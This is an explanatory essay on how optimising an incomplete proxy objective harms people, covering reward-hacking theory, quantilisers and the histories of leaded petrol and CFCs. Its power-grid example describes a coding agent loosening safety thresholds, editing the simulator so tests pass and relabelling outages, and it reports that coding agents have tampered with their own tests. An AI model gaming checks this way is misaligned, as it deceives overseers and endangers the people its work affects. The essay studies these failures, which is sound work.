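If clean air doesn't compete with warmth and quiet, the argument fails at its first step. Suppose warmth and quiet share the budget *w* + *q* ≤ 8, and clean air has a separate limit of 4. Cutting clean air then frees nothing for warmth or quiet, so the robot has no reason to do it. The varnish that had no effect on the builder's savings is an example of this. Using a shared budget means assuming that all the attributes compete, but in a real house a dry wall can improve both warmth and air.

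A lower bound on the neglected attribute also limits the loss. If ventilation through the brickwork keeps clean air from falling below 1, the robot stops at (5.5, 5.5, 1). The occupants then have a utility of 3.41, which is less than they could have had but more than they started with. Neth makes this point against Theorem 2, which shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if the lower bound were low enough. In his example, true utility is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below zero, and the proxy is *x*. The robot ends at about (4.25, 0), which is better for people who started at (2, 2) but worse for people who started at (3, 3).

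The paper's own example has a floor of this kind. A content recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show true utility rising, levelling off and then falling, with an eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen. But because the budget limits the sum of squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two attributes are zero. True utility is then about 14.1 out of a possible 20, so the loss is limited, unlike the loss in the theorem.

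Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. It rules out any utility function that has a minimum, but surely a bad proxy can harm people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Given Theorem 1, a robot that converges on the proxy's maximum must then leave people worse off than they were at the start. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count, where no number of papers can make up for the papers losing all their significance.

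This condition seems better for practical use because people could argue about whether it holds. For the house, they would argue about whether clean air can fall below 0.48. The condition guarantees a smaller loss than Theorem 2 does, and it requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a measure of how much better each one is.

The third way to avoid the loss is to stop in time. Both theorems describe where the process ends but not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy could still serve people well for decades. Switching off the robot while clean air is above 0.48 leaves the occupants better off than they were. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which examines how much information a safe objective must contain, also allows a short objective to do some good if the agent is weak enough.

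### A complete list with the wrong weights

If the builder adds clean air to the proxy, he still has to choose its weight. Suppose he gives ln *a* a weight of one tenth. The robot then divides the budget in proportion to the weights and stops at about (5.71, 5.71, 0.57), where true utility is 2.93, barely above its starting value. With a weight of one hundredth, clean air falls to 0.06 and true utility to 0.76.

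In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. For a bounded set of feasible states, they prove that optimising some such proxy drives true utility to *η* or less exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of *η* or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant's manager is an AI system trained to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One proxy that rises with both is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

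The same paper shows that tests can miss a severe error in an agent's values. In one of its models, an agent passes the designers' check if its values differ from people's by more than a set tolerance on only a small fraction of sampled states. However small the tolerance and the fraction, some set of values passes the check and still ranks the worst state highest. The proof constructs such values by adding a narrow spike to the true utility function at its lowest point. In a simpler railway example, an agent agrees with people about three settings of a junction but ranks the fourth highest, even though it makes two trains collide.

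Cross and colleagues concede that a spike like that isn't a natural result of training. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist but don't estimate how likely one is. Omission seems the more ordinary danger, since a builder who has never heard of the gas will leave it out of the objective even if nothing goes wrong in training.

### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is a robot that leaves the omitted attributes at their starting values. The proxy is then the true utility function with those values filled in, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. If the house starts at (2, 2, 4) and clean air has to stay at 4, the robot stops at (4, 4, 4), which happens to be ideal.

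If it starts at (2, 2, 1), the robot stops at (5.5, 5.5, 1). True utility rises from 1.39 to 3.41, but the occupants never get the cleaner air that would have helped them most. The remedy guarantees that true utility will improve, but not by how much.

This plan is sensible for a harm that people know about and can measure. But the builder of the toxic house can't put clean air on the list of things to preserve if he doesn't know that the sealant affects it. He could instead tell the robot to preserve everything except warmth and quiet. That order would cover the gas even if nobody knew it was toxic, provided the robot could detect the gas or predict its release.

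But nobody can build a house without changing the soil, the light and the chemistry of the indoor air, so an order to change nothing else would make building impossible. A looser order would have to distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't, and the builder can't do that for the gas. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. A later section covers methods that penalise change, which are attempts at a workable version of such an order.

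### Letting the human revise the objective

The second remedy makes the process interactive. At regular intervals the human looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of clean air for a tiny gain in warmth before the first review. The human's best plan is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that doesn't waste resources and gives up an omitted attribute only to gain more of a listed one. They also assume that true utility and *C* are both smooth, and that true utility is concave and *C* is convex, which roughly means that each further gain adds less utility and uses more resources than the last.

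Under these assumptions, Theorem 3 applies to a proxy built from the *J* attributes with the strictly largest sensitivities, with the current values of the others filled in as constants. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any state that the efficient robot can reach with a higher proxy score also has higher true utility. In that neighbourhood, the robot moves resources from things the human currently cares less about to things the human cares more about.

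At (2, 2, 4), the sensitivities are 1/2 for warmth, 1/2 for quiet and 1/4 for clean air, so the builder's choice of warmth and quiet is the right one under the theorem. At (4, 4, 4), all three are 1/4 and the guarantee no longer holds. If the robot has continued to (5, 5, 2), the sensitivity is 1/2 for clean air and 1/5 for each of the other two, and the human should add clean air to the proxy. The reviews have to be frequent enough that the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood between them.

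Combining the remedies gives the strongest result in the paper. In each round, the proxy contains the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. The process then converges to the best state that resources allow.

All of this depends on the protocol's condition that the human "sees" the state. The builder sees only warmth and quiet. As clean air falls from 4 to 0.01, its sensitivity rises from 1/4 to 100, but he has no way to notice. At each review he finds the house warmer and quieter than before, so he renews the same proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a human who never changes the proxy is back in their original model. The builder's reviews therefore don't protect him, and the house still ends at −1.02.

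Neth objects that the method needs measurements of every attribute and of its effect on true utility, and that a human with all those measurements would hardly need a proxy. That is a little too harsh. A city that has to hire people to count cars on side streets might manage one count a year but be unable to give its signals new counts every minute, so it would still need a proxy. Revision works well for a missing measurement of that kind, and for a zero weight, where the readings already exist. It can also help with an unconsidered value if the reviewers ask the people affected, but it doesn't help with an unknown fact.

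Neth's own suggestion requires less knowledge. The human needs to know only whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stops the robot when it gets worse. The builder wouldn't have to identify the gas, or even suspect the air, as long as he noticed that the occupants were ill. Neth sees two difficulties, delay and attribution, and both arise in the toxic house. If illness takes two years to appear and the robot adjusts the house every month, it will have made 24 further adjustments before anyone shows symptoms. The occupants may then attribute their illness to a bad winter instead of the house.

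### Simulated agents of rising capability

The theorems don't show how quickly true utility falls. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with agents of increasing capability. They used the traffic simulation described earlier, simulations of the response to a COVID outbreak and of insulin dosing for people with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

In four of the five cases where true reward fell, the drop was sudden. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, meaning capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes in kind. The switch from merging cars to stopping one on the ramp is an example. True reward also dropped sharply with a pandemic proxy that left out the political cost of restrictions, an omission similar to the one in the house.

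The house declines smoothly because its robot moves through neighbouring states, but an agent that discovers a new strategy can cause a sudden drop. Sudden drops are worse for monitoring because a designer who plots true reward against capability sees no warning before the threshold. The five cases came from experiments designed to produce conflict between proxy and true reward, so they don't show how often sudden drops occur elsewhere.

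Pan and colleagues proposed detecting such changes by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Their simple detectors worked better on some tasks than on others. The idea is attractive for unknown harms because it involves checking for unfamiliar behaviour instead of a particular kind of damage. Someone still has to decide whether the behaviour is harmful, which is much easier with a car parked on a ramp than with a new sealant.

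This early evidence came from small agents in simulators. Later work generalised the theory and tested language models. As *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts, Skalse and colleagues (2022) defined a proxy as unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They found that essentially no useful proxy meets that standard. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that optimising a language model too far against a reward model, which predicts human judgements, lowers true reward.

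Under Skalse's definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours the wrong way round. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this doesn't determine whether the behaviour an agent actually learns is harmful or beneficial, let alone catastrophic. Pan's results are consistent with this, since four of the nine proxies caused no drop.

Some recent work tries to limit the loss. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small simulated world in which the proxy is a cheap sensor's reading and the true objective is the cleaning actually done. An agent trained only on the proxy found two ways to exploit the difference. The researchers then derived an exact equation linking the proxy, the true reward and a cost signal. With a hard limit on the cost, the equation guarantees a minimum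 level of true performance. The guarantee depends on a cost signal that captures the difference between the sensor's reading and the cleaning done. The researchers could write that signal because they had built the difference into the simulation.

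## An agent that runs a power grid, and how much a safe objective must say

The researchers who built the cleaning world knew every way its sensor could mislead because they had put the errors there, but a company that gives an agent real work has to guess where the errors are. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy give a lower bound, in bits, on how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about people's preferences before its objective became safe.

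In their example, an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that manages its grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests, which the company uses to check performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Both parts of the score look excellent, but the grid now runs closer to a catastrophic blackout.

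The objective leaves out the grid's safety margin. The company had considered that margin, since its tests were meant to catch this kind of risk. Loosening the thresholds is gaming the score, while editing the simulator is tampering with it. Coding agents have already tampered with their own tests.

Once an engineer notices, the company can penalise changes to the thresholds and lock the simulator. The agent might then log outages as planned maintenance, or permanently disconnect a district with bad lines so that it can't have any more outages. Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once someone has identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Yudkowsky made much the same argument with the Outcome Pump, but Marklund and colleagues try to quantify how much the objective would have to specify.

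### Doing nothing and pursuing the wrong goal

In their model, an outcome is the whole record of what the agent observes from now on, such as prompts, incoming data and logs. A policy is a rule for acting. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer knows this reward but can send only a limited message about it, and the agent builds a proxy reward from the message. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

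This kind of objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. A deontological objective scores the agent's actions, for example by how closely they match an expert's. A consequentialist objective lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. It would also let the builder of the toxic house penalise lung disease without having heard of the gas. The risk is that the agent may use any method to reach the outcome.

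Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about either the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised neural network falls over and lies there. It is useless, but also too incompetent to do much damage. The best expected true reward from such a policy is called the contemporary value. For the grid, this is the value when humans keep managing it and the agent does nothing.

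An uninformed reward function also contains no information about the environment or people's preferences, but here a capable agent pursues it. Suppose a random network scores every camera image, and a superintelligent robot does everything it can to see high-scoring images. The resulting world may look nothing like the one people know. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal in this way.

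Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and call performance below it catastrophic. "Catastrophic" can therefore include quite mild failures. If the company sets its threshold at the contemporary value, any expected loss compared with leaving the grid alone counts as a catastrophe.

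### How many bits a safe objective needs

Theorem 1 also uses the attainability of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring that outcome about. Expected attainability averages this over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. If the agent's expected performance reaches the threshold *V*, then

information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *b*)

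Here *a* is the highest expected attainability of any outcome, and *b* is a baseline term, equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of performance under an arbitrary goal. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Marklund and colleagues prove the bound first for a toy problem in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, all independently. The agent finds out which outcomes are attainable and produces the one the proxy ranks highest.

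1. Give every outcome a random label from one to a million, then draw one label. The outcomes with that label are the attainable ones. Each outcome still has an independent one-in-a-million chance.
2. The designer has to settle the proxy before the draw. Among the outcomes with any given label, the proxy ranks one highest, and the agent will produce it if that label comes up. So the proxy amounts to a list of a million choices.
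3. The agent's expected performance is the share of those choices that are safe. Uninformed choices would be safe 1% of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 requires half of them to be safe.
4. Raising the chance that one choice is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least *D*(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.33 bits, of information about which outcomes with that label are safe.
5. Since the outcomes are independent, learning about one label reveals nothing about the others. The designer has to supply an average of 2.33 bits for each of a million labels. Concentrating on some labels and neglecting others doesn't reduce the total, because *D* is convex.

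The proxy therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits. The factor of a million arises because the designer needs a contingency plan. Naming one safe outcome takes few bits, but that outcome will almost certainly turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy also has to rank the alternatives correctly.

With the threshold at 0.5, the bound for other values is as follows.

| Highest attainability | Baseline term 0.01 | Baseline term one in a billion |
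|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 291 bytes | 1.7 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 291 kilobytes | 1.7 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 291 megabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.7 terabytes |

Making arbitrary goals ten million times worse increases the bound only about sixfold, because the baseline term enters through a logarithm. Attainability enters directly, so the bound depends mostly on it. The 291 kilobytes in the second row are enough to store the text of a short novel.

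A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so conveying the 291 kilobytes takes at least 2.3 million choices. A hundred people, each making a choice every ten seconds for eight hours a day, could make that many in just over eight days. At an attainability of one in a trillion, they would need about 22,000 years.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger figure for the coding agent. They suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their figure is larger because each outcome needs more bits; the attainability is no smaller than in the table. For *D* to reach even one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term must be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

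That isn't absurd if the comparison is with every conceivable string of sensor readings, since nearly all of them are noise. But a real grid can't produce most of those strings, and harmless records may be fairly common among the ones it can produce. The model rules this out by assuming that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. The terabytes therefore seem to measure the length of a full description of an outcome, and a designer can need far less than that to pick out a safe one.

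The bound is also only a necessary condition. The builder could send gigabytes about staircases and kitchens without affecting the choice of sealant.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Independence between outcomes is the least realistic assumption. A company that dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them, so the instruction "avoid blackouts" covers a vast number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a partial answer in Theorem 2, which divides outcomes into cells. Rewards are the same throughout a cell and independent between cells, so an agent that learns the reward of one outcome knows the reward of every outcome in its cell. The bound keeps the same form but uses the attainability of cells instead of individual outcomes.

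They argue that this barely helps. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is exactly as hard to attain as any one of its outcomes, so a factor in the millions stays in the millions.

But outcomes that people value equally need not be attainable together. Suppose that a quiet year on the grid has a million equally likely versions, which differ only in the weather and which the company values equally. The agent can't choose the weather, so each version has an attainability of at most one in a million. But a good agent can produce a quiet year in almost any weather, so the attainability of the whole cell is close to 1. The bound falls from 2.33 million bits to little more than two bits.

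Theorem 2 therefore doesn't settle the matter in Marklund and colleagues' favour, but it doesn't settle it against them either, because it treats the division into cells as known. Somebody has to tell the agent that a year with a disconnected district isn't a quiet year, even though the outage log looks the same. The designer may have to put the information saved by generalising back into the description of what counts as similar. How much is an empirical question that the theorems don't resolve.

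A very short objective can also be safe if the company asks for very little. For example, the company could reward the agent for leaving the code alone, which the agent can do in any environment. This would preserve roughly the contemporary value, provided the agent didn't go to extremes to guarantee its inactivity, as Armstrong's widget maker might. The hard problem is to find a short objective that is both safe and useful.

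The model also requires the designer to fix the objective before the agent learns about the world. This assumption accounts for the whole factor of a million in the toy proof. If the designer could send a message after the draw, the message would only need to contain information about one label, and 2.33 bits could replace 2.33 million.

Marklund and colleagues name this kind of continued learning as a possible remedy. The designer can react to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or find evidence of people's wishes in its environment. Asking "may I raise this threshold?" would help a great deal with the grid, but a similar question would help the builder of the toxic house much less, because the builder would readily approve the sealant.

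The agent in the model knows its environment perfectly and maximises the proxy exactly. In practice, companies often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, stop training early and deploy them with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that these systems don't explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective once deployed, although some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did. It remains an open question when such systems are safe.

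### Whether a better objective is worth its price

The bound concerns how much a safe objective must specify, and Neth offers a way to decide whether specifying that much is worthwhile. He defines ideal proxy loss as the highest true utility available minus the true utility after the agent has maximised the proxy. Actual proxy loss is today's true utility minus that same final utility.

In the three-attribute house with ventilated brickwork, utility started at 2.77, the robot stopped at 3.41, and the best available was 4.16. The robot fell 0.75 short of the best, which is the ideal loss, and improved on the start by 0.64, which makes the actual loss −0.64. If finding and using the true objective uses up *c* units of utility, it is worth doing only when *c* is at most the ideal loss. When *c* is too high, the choice is between the proxy and the status quo, and the proxy is better if the actual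 loss is negative.

Neth's Actual Balance condition, described earlier, makes the actual loss positive. His weaker condition, Minimal Balance, makes only the ideal loss positive. It holds if every best available state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Neth supports it by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would leave something for at least one person excluded from the bargaining. He also considers using several proxies at once, but all of them may miss something nobody can measure. The grid's agent has two proxies, outages and tests, and can satisfy both while the safety margin disappears.

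Cross and colleagues look instead at how accurate a test of the agent's values must be. In their finite model, designers accept an agent if its values differ from people's in no more than a set share of possible states. If people consider none of the *N* states perfect, the test excludes every catastrophic value function only when that share is below 1/*N*, which means that only an exact copy of people's values can pass. A railway junction with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 states, so even an error rate of one in a million is too high to rule out catastrophe.

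The requirement is less strict if people would be fully content with many of the states. Suppose 10,000 of the junction's settings are perfect. A catastrophic value function has to assign wrong values to all of them as well as to the worst setting, so any tolerance below about 0.95% excludes it. The weather example relied on the same effect, because a target is easier to specify when many outcomes are equally good.

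Cross and colleagues would need a prior probability for every possible value function to estimate how often training produces a catastrophic one. They consider favouring simple functions, but simplicity depends on the reference computer used to measure it, and the choice of computer can make the probability of catastrophe as large or small as one likes. Marklund and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, about expected performance, that covers every proxy with too little information. They can do this because they supply a prior in which rewards are independent across outcomes, which is the hardest of their assumptions to believe.

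### When some optimisation is better than none

Marklund and colleagues also show that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They start from a distribution *P*₀ spread evenly over the best uninformed policies. The agent then chooses a distribution *P* that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − *D*(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent keeps its starting distribution. As λ grows, the penalty for departing from that distribution matters less. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by *e* to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Cross and colleagues use the same formula as one example of an optimiser, calling it "Boltzmann", but their theorems concern the limit as λ grows without bound.

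These invented numbers for the grid illustrate what happens before that limit. The agent can leave things alone, replace worn parts early or loosen the thresholds. In that order, the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, the true values are 0, 1 and −100, and the starting probabilities are 50%, 49.99% and 0.01%.

| Pressure λ | Chance of loosened thresholds | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
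| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 1.02 | −1.90 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.82 | −81.3 |

At first the agent mostly moves from doing nothing to better maintenance, and later it moves from maintenance to loosened thresholds. Between λ = 4 and λ = 5 the proxy score hardly changes, but the expected damage is already serious.

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, generalises the first improvement. For any limit on information, however tight, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true value above the contemporary value. The theorem requires some chance that the starting policies differ in true performance. The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Better policies score slightly higher on this proxy on average, so a slight increase in pressure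 from zero raises true value at a rate proportional to the variance in true performance among the starting policies.

This result shows only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, not how to find them or how large the gain would be. The assumption of independent noise is also generous, because an omitted harm isn't noise when it helps raise the score. In the toxic house, each unit of gas took away three units of the occupants' health. Even a search through ten designs left them worse off on average than a random choice, so a company with that kind of proxy has no safe level of pressure to find.

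Another way to limit pressure is Neth's advice to stop when life gets worse, which he calls chill optimisation. He points out that it assumes the agent will let people switch it off. It has a further problem on the grid, where loosened thresholds reduce outages until the day of the blackout, so customers would see things getting better until it was too late to stop.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct limit, the quantiliser. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximiser would take the most profitable action whatever its other effects. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

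With *q* at one tenth, a quantiliser makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. In general the factor is at most 1/*q*, so the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the starting distribution. This includes harms nobody has identified, so the quantiliser is one of the few remedies that could work when the relevant fact is unknown.

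In the grid example, a quantiliser with *q* set to one tenth loosens the thresholds 0.1% of the time and has an expected true value of 0.90, which is better than any value in the table. The expected value falls to −0.01 when *q* is one hundredth and to −9.1 when it is one thousandth. The designer still has to choose *q* without knowing how bad the hidden harm is, and a cautious choice gives up most of the gains a capable agent could find.

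The protection also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If it makes ten in a row and draws each from the top tenth, a disastrous sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely as under the starting distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends on the current state and action. It gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so computing a quantilising policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. The designer still needs a starting distribution whose long-run effects are acceptable.

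A quantiliser works best when the harm is concentrated in a few unusual actions, such as loosening the thresholds. It does little about a harm that rises steadily with the score. In the earlier model of the toxic house, the highest-scoring tenth of designs emit 1.24 standard deviations more gas than average. If each unit of gas reduces the occupants' health by three units, they would be better off with a design picked at random from the full set.

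*When to use quantilization* divides the true reward into the part a teacher writes down and an implicit part the teacher leaves out. In Taylor's original setting, the implicit part is never positive, so an omission can only hide harm. For the more general case, the post assumes that teachers may forget some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Without this assumption, no method could guarantee good performance.

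That assumption is reasonable for the electricity company, whose engineers know not to loosen thresholds and rarely do. It is much weaker for a harm that nobody has discovered. The builder may have used the toxic sealant in every house he has built, and if the quantiliser takes its ordinary designs from his records, every design it can choose will contain the sealant.

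## Leaded petrol, refrigerants and airtight buildings

Real industries, like the builder with his sealant, have made harmful choices part of ordinary practice. In the twentieth century, engineers chose a petrol additive, a family of refrigerants and a building ventilation standard to meet goals they could measure, and each choice damaged the air. The optimisers in all three cases were people, so these histories show how long a harm left out of the goal can last even when the optimiser can notice it and care.

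### Leaded petrol

Engine knock is the rattle that occurs when fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong moment. It limits how far an engine can compress its fuel, and so how much power it can produce. In 1916, researchers at General Motors under Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley began a broad search for an additive that would stop knock. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL* that they had found many candidates by December 1921, when they discovered that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead would treat a gallon of petrol. Ethyl alcohol worked as well if it made up 10% to 20% of the fuel. But treating a gallon with lead cost only a penny, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

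The companies optimised for less engine knock, lower costs and higher profit, and ignored what came out of the exhaust. A car driven 10,000 miles a year at 15 miles to the gallon would burn between 1.3 and 2.7 kilograms of tetraethyl lead, which is nearly two-thirds lead by weight.

Lead was already known to be toxic. Roman writers had described its effects, and the physician Alice Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in a study of Illinois workers. Warnings about leaded petrol came before it first went on sale in February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes a letter from October 1922 in which a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably stay near the ground on busy streets. An official there suggested experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a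 year and that ordinary use of the fuel should show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General asked about safety soon afterwards, Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By the late summer of 1924, the contract gave the additive's makers a veto over publication. Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their letters to one another in case the press saw them.

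Rosner and Markowitz report that five men died and 35 fell seriously ill in late October 1924, out of 49 who worked on the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Kovarik counts seven deaths at that plant, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two at General Motors in Ohio. Midgley washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday about a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning.

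The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau released preliminary findings that cleared the exhaust fumes. Critics pointed out that the researchers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel anyway.

On 20 May 1925, the Surgeon General brought the two sides together at a conference in Washington. Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Corporation, which the additive's makers had set up to sell it. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and argued that its risk to health could not be judged apart from the country's need for fuel. The physiologist Yandell Henderson wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave a month earlier, in which he predicted that the poisoning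 would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist who was also a consultant for Ethyl without the public's knowledge, answered that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisonings.

Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, only some of whom used leaded petrol. After seven months the committee reported no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use might create conditions it had not studied and that even small amounts of lead stored in the body might cause chronic disease later, and it said the government must continue the research. The government did not continue it, and scientists employed by Ethyl took over.

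One committee member had estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. He relied on a test from Ethyl's laboratory in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that the air in major cities held more than 1 microgram per cubic metre when leaded petrol was in use, at least 50 times his estimate.

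Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead until the 1960s. He argued that everyone naturally has some lead in their body and that it does no harm below a threshold. His work put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults, more than 20 times the level at which US doctors now intervene for a child. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Lead had contaminated earlier researchers' samples and laboratories, so they, like Kehoe, had mistaken modern levels for natural ones.

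The damage that small doses of lead do to children's intelligence came to light even later. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence to 1979, 56 years after sales began, so part of the harm was unknown in 1925. But physicians already knew enough to justify measuring the lead in streets and in people, and the companies and the government chose not to. Leaded petrol is mainly a case of a missing measurement, but they also gave almost no weight to the warnings they received.

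The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972 and issued it in December 1973. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the agency decided that it didn't need irrefutable evidence of harm before acting, which moved it towards Henderson's position of half a century earlier. Lead was also phased out because it ruins the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to remove other pollutants from exhaust. Leaded petrol was off the US market by 1986. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

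Chen and colleagues put total emissions at more than nine million tonnes. They conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half of the world's population had blood lead levels that would trigger action today. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure. That is 2.6 points per person on average, and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from petrol consumption, and their total includes losses due to lead from other sources such as paint.

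The same researchers' later paper, *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (McFarland, Reuben and Hauer, 2025), attributes 151 million extra cases of mental disorder to lead. The figure depends on the known associations between lead and mental illness being causal, which is less certain than lead's effect on IQ. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a UN Environment Programme press release, cites an estimate that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

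### From CFCs to trifluoroacetic acid

In 1928, Midgley turned to refrigerants. Those in use included ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked, and some could burn. Midgley's team looked for a compound with a suitable boiling point that was neither toxic nor flammable. They chose a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, which manufacturers later sold as Freon. In 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of it in front of an audience of chemists and used it to blow out a candle. This demonstration was fairer than the hand-washing, because the gas was in fact safe to breathe in that quantity and didn't burn.

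CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. The British scientist James Lovelock detected them in air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas would eventually go. They calculated that it would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

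Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of each cycle, so it can repeat the process many thousands of times. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

The harm from CFCs was truly unknown in 1928. Midgley could not have listed ozone damage among his criteria, and a panel of doctors and fire inspectors would have approved his choice. The harm was also linked to the score, just as the gas was in the toxic house. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the stratosphere intact, so a search for safe refrigerants led towards the compounds that damaged ozone.

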